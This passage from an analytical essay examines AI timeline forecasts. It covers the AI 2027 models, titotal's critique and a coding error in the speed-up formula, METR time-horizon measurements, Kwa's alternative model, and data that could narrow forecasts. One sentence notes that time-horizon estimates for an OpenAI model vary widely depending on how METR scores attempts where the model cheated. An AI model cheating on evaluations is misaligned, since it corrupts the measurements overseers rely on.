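| Gradual speed-up, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress stalls | Never | Never |

The forecasters liked this part of the critique and wrote that it would have suited their own blog. They saw it as a reason to publish several scenarios rather than none.

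Later events count against some of these curves. No company was known to have a superhuman coder by the end of November 2026, so the two fastest curves look wrong. METR's measurements ran well ahead of the long-run trend, so that curve looks too slow. The two curves in between, with dates from mid-2027 to mid-2031, remain possible, though progress could still stall.

titotal had recommended estimating the long-run trend instead of the recent pace, because a burst of fast progress may be temporary. thezvi objected that this comes close to assuming there is a normal pace to return to, when the question is whether the pace itself is changing. The later data favour thezvi on this point, although nobody could have known that from the 11 points available in June 2025.

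Even the recent doubling time is hard to pin down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, and GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, had one of 26 minutes. Counted from Claude's release in February, this implies a doubling time of about seven months. Counted from 1 April, when the forecasters' simulations started with the same 15 minutes, it implies a little over five. (AI Futures Project gives about four, but it counts the interval as 3.2 months when it is 4.2.)

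By early December 2025, the forecasters had raised their estimate of the doubling time from 4.5 months to between 5.5 and 6 months. A month later, METR published a doubling time of 89 days for 50 percent horizons.

### Running the model backwards

A model that fits the present should also give sensible values for the past. titotal ran the April 2025 method backwards and got a factor of about 0.6 for AI's effect on research speed in 2022. Taken literally, that figure means AI tools made researchers 40 percent slower that year.

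The cause was the coding error mentioned earlier. Lifland's median estimates were that AI made research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. The model needed a formula for the time in between. If x is the share of the distance covered, the code used

1.1 × (8.5/1.1)^x,

which multiplies the whole factor by the same amount at every step. Lifland had meant to do this only with the gain from AI, the part above 1:

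1 + 0.1 × 75^x.

| Position | Formula in the code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent of the distance before the start | 0.60 | 1.03 |
| Start, early 2025 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two formulas agree at both ends, so someone who checked only today's value and the final one would have missed the error. It showed up in the values for past dates, but it also affected the forecast, because the code greatly overstated AI's contribution at the halfway point.

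With the error fixed, the curve with faster doublings fits METR's past data much better. The forecasters admit that this was partly luck, since they hadn't tried it before publishing. The curve with steady doublings now fits the three earliest points worse and the points from 2024 on better.

They also compared the intended formula with estimates of how much AI had sped up research in earlier years, and found rough agreement. But the estimates came from six people, all of whom had worked on the forecast or with the AI Futures Project. The comparison shows that the formula now roughly matches what those six people believe about the past, but nobody has measurements to compare it with.

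The two sides also disagree about how much a poor back-cast should count. The forecasters point out that METR's series joins three sets of tasks with different properties, and they give little weight to models before GPT-3.5. They find it odd to credit GPT-3 with a time horizon of two seconds. titotal found it convenient that one of their graphs left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look better. Distrusting the early points seems reasonable, but a bend in a trend is easiest to see over many years, and without those points only a few years of data remain.

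### Code that differed from the write-up

titotal's other main charge was that readers could not tell from the write-up what the code did. The second April 2025 method starts from the date when AI saturates the RE-Bench tests, and the write-up fitted a logistic curve to past scores to find that date. The simulations did not use the result. Each forecaster entered a range of his own instead, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, far wider than the range from the curve.

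The forecasters replied that the curve had informed their ranges and that the write-up listed these ranges. They have since made this clearer. titotal withdrew a claim that the write-up left the ranges out altogether. But the forecasters largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose, and they removed it from their next model.

The forecasters used a logistic curve, which levels off at a maximum, and assumed a maximum score of 2.0, above what they thought the best human could achieve. When titotal let the data determine the maximum, the fit implied that AI had almost reached it already, below the level the method counts as saturation. titotal did not believe this result either. Data from the rising part of a logistic curve provide very little information about where it will level off.

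A separate argument concerned a graph on the *AI 2027* website that showed time horizons rising steeply towards 2027. Two of the scenario's authors later cited new AI models as weak evidence for the curve. titotal established that the timelines model had not produced it. Lifland had drawn a simplified version because he ran out of time, and it also contained an error. The forecasters apologised, but noted that the curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the model, so comparing the new data with the real model would have favoured them more. They were right about the direction of the error, but for months people had been checking new data against a curve that no model had produced.

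### What the corrections did to the date

The forecasters published several dates, which are easy to mix up. All the medians below use Lifland's parameters.

| Model or forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time-horizon method, April 2025, as published | Superhuman coder | August 2027 |
| Same method, only the speed-up formula corrected | Superhuman coder | About nine months later |
| Same method, all corrections | Superhuman coder | November 2029 |
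| Benchmark-and-gaps method, April 2025, as published | Superhuman coder | December 2028 |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2030 |
| Lifland's own forecast, based on that model | Automated coder | Mid-2032 |

(The date of January 2027 mentioned earlier comes from a single run of the published time-horizon method, with median parameters and faster doublings. August 2027 is the median of its Monte Carlo runs.)

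Of the mistakes titotal found, the forecasters measured the separate effect of only one, the speed-up formula. The 27-month total also includes the effects of problems that another critic, Peter Johnson, pointed out and of a few small improvements the forecasters made themselves. It does not include the December 2025 redesign.

The corrections lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55 percent to about 30 percent. AI Futures Project calls revisions of this size normal in a young field. As an example, Kokotajlo cites an OpenAI employee's forecast that running transformative AI would take eight to ten orders of magnitude more computing power than running GPT-4, a figure Kokotajlo considered far off.

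*AI 2027* mainly claims that such a system could plausibly arrive by 2027, and a 30 percent probability still supports that claim. The headline median changed, though, without any new information about AI.

### One parameter, two decades

The December 2025 model keeps the assumption about faster doublings but measures them in effective compute instead of months. Its *doubling difficulty growth factor* sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the one before. At a value of 0.9, each doubling takes 10 percent fewer orders of magnitude of effective compute than the last. Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this assumption can move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

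A small example shows why. Suppose that AI has a time horizon of two hours, that effective compute grows tenfold a year, and that the horizon's next doubling takes six months. The table shows how long it would take to reach a horizon of one year of work (2,000 hours) or ten years.

| Compared with the last, each doubling takes | One year of work | Ten years of work |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent less | 2.2 years | 2.4 years |
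| 10 percent less | 3.3 years | 3.8 years |
| The same | 5 years | 6.6 years |
| 10 percent more | 8 years | 12.7 years |

The parameter also determines how much other disagreements matter. If each doubling takes 20 percent less time than the last, raising the required horizon from one year of work to ten delays the predicted date by less than two months, compared with almost five years if each doubling takes 10 percent more. Lifland and Jurkovic disagreed greatly about the horizon a superhuman coder needs, but in a model with fast enough doublings, their disagreement would hardly affect the predicted date.

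These curves are close together over the observable range. Three doublings take the horizon from two hours to 16, about the longest that METR can measure reliably. If each doubling takes 10 percent less or more time than the last, the curve reaches 16 hours less than two months before or after the steady one. A two-month difference would be very hard to detect, because companies release models irregularly and METR's estimates for each have wide error ranges.

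The dates from Kwa's own model, which leaves out time horizons, vary less. In his sensitivity analysis, the median date stays before 2036 unless going from 50 to 73 percent automation takes more than about 37 times as much effective compute, and even a fairly pessimistic value of 0.9 for β gives 2034. But he tested the parameters one at a time, within ranges he chose, and kept his equations fixed, so the small variation in dates doesn't show that the model is right.

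### What simulation ranges leave out

The Monte Carlo runs of April 2025 drew most parameters at random thousands of times, but every run used the same wrong speed-up formula. The resulting dates were widely spread, but the spread did not account for a possible error in the formula, and correcting the formula moved the whole distribution. The runs with faster doublings also all used exactly 10 percent, so the spread left out uncertainty about one of the most influential numbers in the model. An update in May 2025 gave that number a range.

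When titotal argued that even the wide ranges understated the uncertainty, the forecasters agreed to some extent and said they also allow for uncertainty outside the model. For example, Lifland used his judgement to move his forecast from late 2030 to mid-2032, to allow for unknown mistakes and a shortage of training data.

An adjustment of about a year and a half is small given this group's record, since the corrections to the April method came to 27 months. It also assumes that the direction of the errors is known. A shortage of training data would clearly delay AI, but correcting an undiscovered mistake could move the forecast date earlier as easily as later. Allowing for such mistakes should widen the distribution at both ends, whether or not it changes the median.

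A missing step in the model can matter more than any parameter. An AI safety researcher who commented on the AI Futures Project reply thinks it more likely than not that superintelligence will require at least one further breakthrough, because current systems are still poor at pursuing goals over long periods. Suppose a model gives a 50 percent chance of some milestone by a certain date. If there is an even chance that a breakthrough must come first, and a 30 percent chance that it would come in time, the overall probability is at most

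0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 50 = 32.5 percent.

Sampling from the original equations cannot produce this figure, because they leave out a step. Someone has to think of that step and guess how likely it is.

### What METR's tests can't measure

Better time-horizon data would not soon show which model is right. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, the longest of which take people about 30 hours. The time horizons required for an automated coder or a superhuman coder are months or years. AI Futures Project defines these requirements using an imagined extension of METR's task set, which it accepts nobody could practically build. To establish how long people take on 20 one-year projects, METR would have to pay for at least 20 years of skilled work.

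Measurements near the limit can also depend on how METR scores attempts in which the model cheated. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, the estimated horizon ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on that choice. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months.

The definition of success also differs between the data and the forecasts. The AI Futures Project requires an AI to finish as quickly as a typical programmer at the company and to use no more than a proportionate share of the company's computing power. METR's original paper set no such limits. The forecasters think this has made little difference so far, but it could matter more as companies find ways to get better results by using more computation.

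Forecasters can also agree about benchmark scores and still disagree about when very advanced AI will arrive. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected it before 2030 tended to predict higher scores. But some people expect it late because they think benchmarks are a poor measure of real work, not because they expect low scores. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the company Mechanize. New benchmark results can't resolve that disagreement, because both sides may have predicted them correctly.

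Kwa's model avoids time horizons, but there is little past data to test it on. He would like to run it on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated so little research before 2025. The AI Futures Project estimates that AI made research only 3 to 8 percent faster during 2024. With the example values used earlier, making human labour 5 percent more effective raises research output by about 1 percent. Estimates of how fast software efficiency grows range from threefold to tenfold a year, so a 1 percent effect would be too small to detect, and a version of the model with no automation would fit those years equally well.

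### Is a flawed model better than a guess?

titotal's broader complaint was about false precision. The scenario came with five research appendices, simulation code and detailed graphs, and titotal thought a casual reader would take the forecast for a rigorous extrapolation. titotal had seen people base life decisions on it. In physics, a model needs a strong theoretical justification or a good match with existing data before anyone relies on it, and in titotal's view this one had neither. titotal offered no alternative forecast and advised making plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

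The forecasters answered that people can't avoid assumptions about when advanced AI will arrive. A student who goes to law school, for example, pays a large cost now for a career that lasts decades, and ignoring AI as too speculative when making that choice amounts to betting that it is far away. They wrote that the choice is between "vibes" alone and vibes with a model, and they prefer the model. They added that "extreme uncertainty" is not clear guidance, because it could mean that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, which gives only a 0.5 percent chance in the next five, or it could mean giving some weight to what people at AI companies expect, which gives a far higher chance.

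thezvi takes the forecasters' side on this, because people have to make their decisions before better evidence exists. He agrees with titotal, though, that most people who publish AI timelines are too certain, and adds that the error could go in either direction.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland describes a similar trade-off for the scenario itself. A vague account is more likely to be true, but a detailed one gives people specific hypotheses to examine.

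Using models rather than unaided intuition seems justified, mainly because other people can inspect a model. titotal could find a nine-month error because the forecasters had published their code, and a hunch can't be checked that way. The economist Tyler Cowen took the episode as proof that such work needs traditional peer review. thezvi replied that this *was* peer review, and it was at least thorough.

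This doesn't answer the complaint about presentation. When a forecaster's hunch goes into the code as a range and comes out as part of a smooth probability curve, the model adds little except an appearance of rigour. The forecasters have since added a notice that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. They could also report less precise results. A student who would skip law school if the chance of AGI within three years were above 20 percent would make the same decision at 30 percent as at 55, so specifying a month and year doesn't help that student.

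### Measurements that would narrow the range

The most useful new data would come from inside AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues name three main unknowns: how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing there, how companies divide their research spending, and how much AI contributes directly, for example as a share of technical advances. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI for their own research.

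Several of the requests are fairly simple. Companies could publish the compute used to train each model since 2024, which outsiders can only estimate roughly. They could list staff by seniority and separate researchers from engineers. They could measure efficiency gains separately on small and large models to show whether new algorithms help only at large scale.

It is harder to find out whether the supply of compute limits research. The ideal experiment would give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but this would be expensive. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

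The survey might not distinguish the competing models well. If labour and compute matter equally, doubling the researchers raises output by 41 percent in the Cobb-Douglas form and by 33 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Few managers could tell these increases apart. The two forms differ far more with ten times the researchers, as in the earlier table, but no manager has experienced such a change.

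Kwa's list focuses on two numbers in his own model. The first is the share of research tasks that AI can do now. METR suggests estimating it from records of people using coding agents, with one automated judge to decide whether the agent succeeded and another to rate how hard the task was. Randomised trials and staff surveys would also help. The second is how quickly that share rises as AI improves. Researchers could repeat the same trial over several years, list what companies automate each year, or give older AI models the tasks that people now give to newer ones.

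Two good trials a year apart could narrow Kwa's range considerably. Suppose AI can do 40 percent of research tasks at the time of the first trial and effective compute then grows 13-fold. At the slow end of his range, AI can do about 55 percent of tasks a year later, which makes human labour 2.2 times as productive as without AI. At the fast end, AI can do 79 percent, which makes labour 4.7 times as productive. A randomised trial should detect that difference, but a staff survey might not, given how much surveys can overstate the gain.

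Researchers would still need to combine the trials with data on compute and algorithms. If the share of automated tasks rose from 40 to 65 percent in a year, Kwa's parameter 1/v would be about 2.0 assuming software efficiency had grown threefold, and 3.2 assuming it had grown tenfold. Going from 40 to 99 percent automation would take about 22,000 times as much effective compute with the first value and about nine million times as much with the second.
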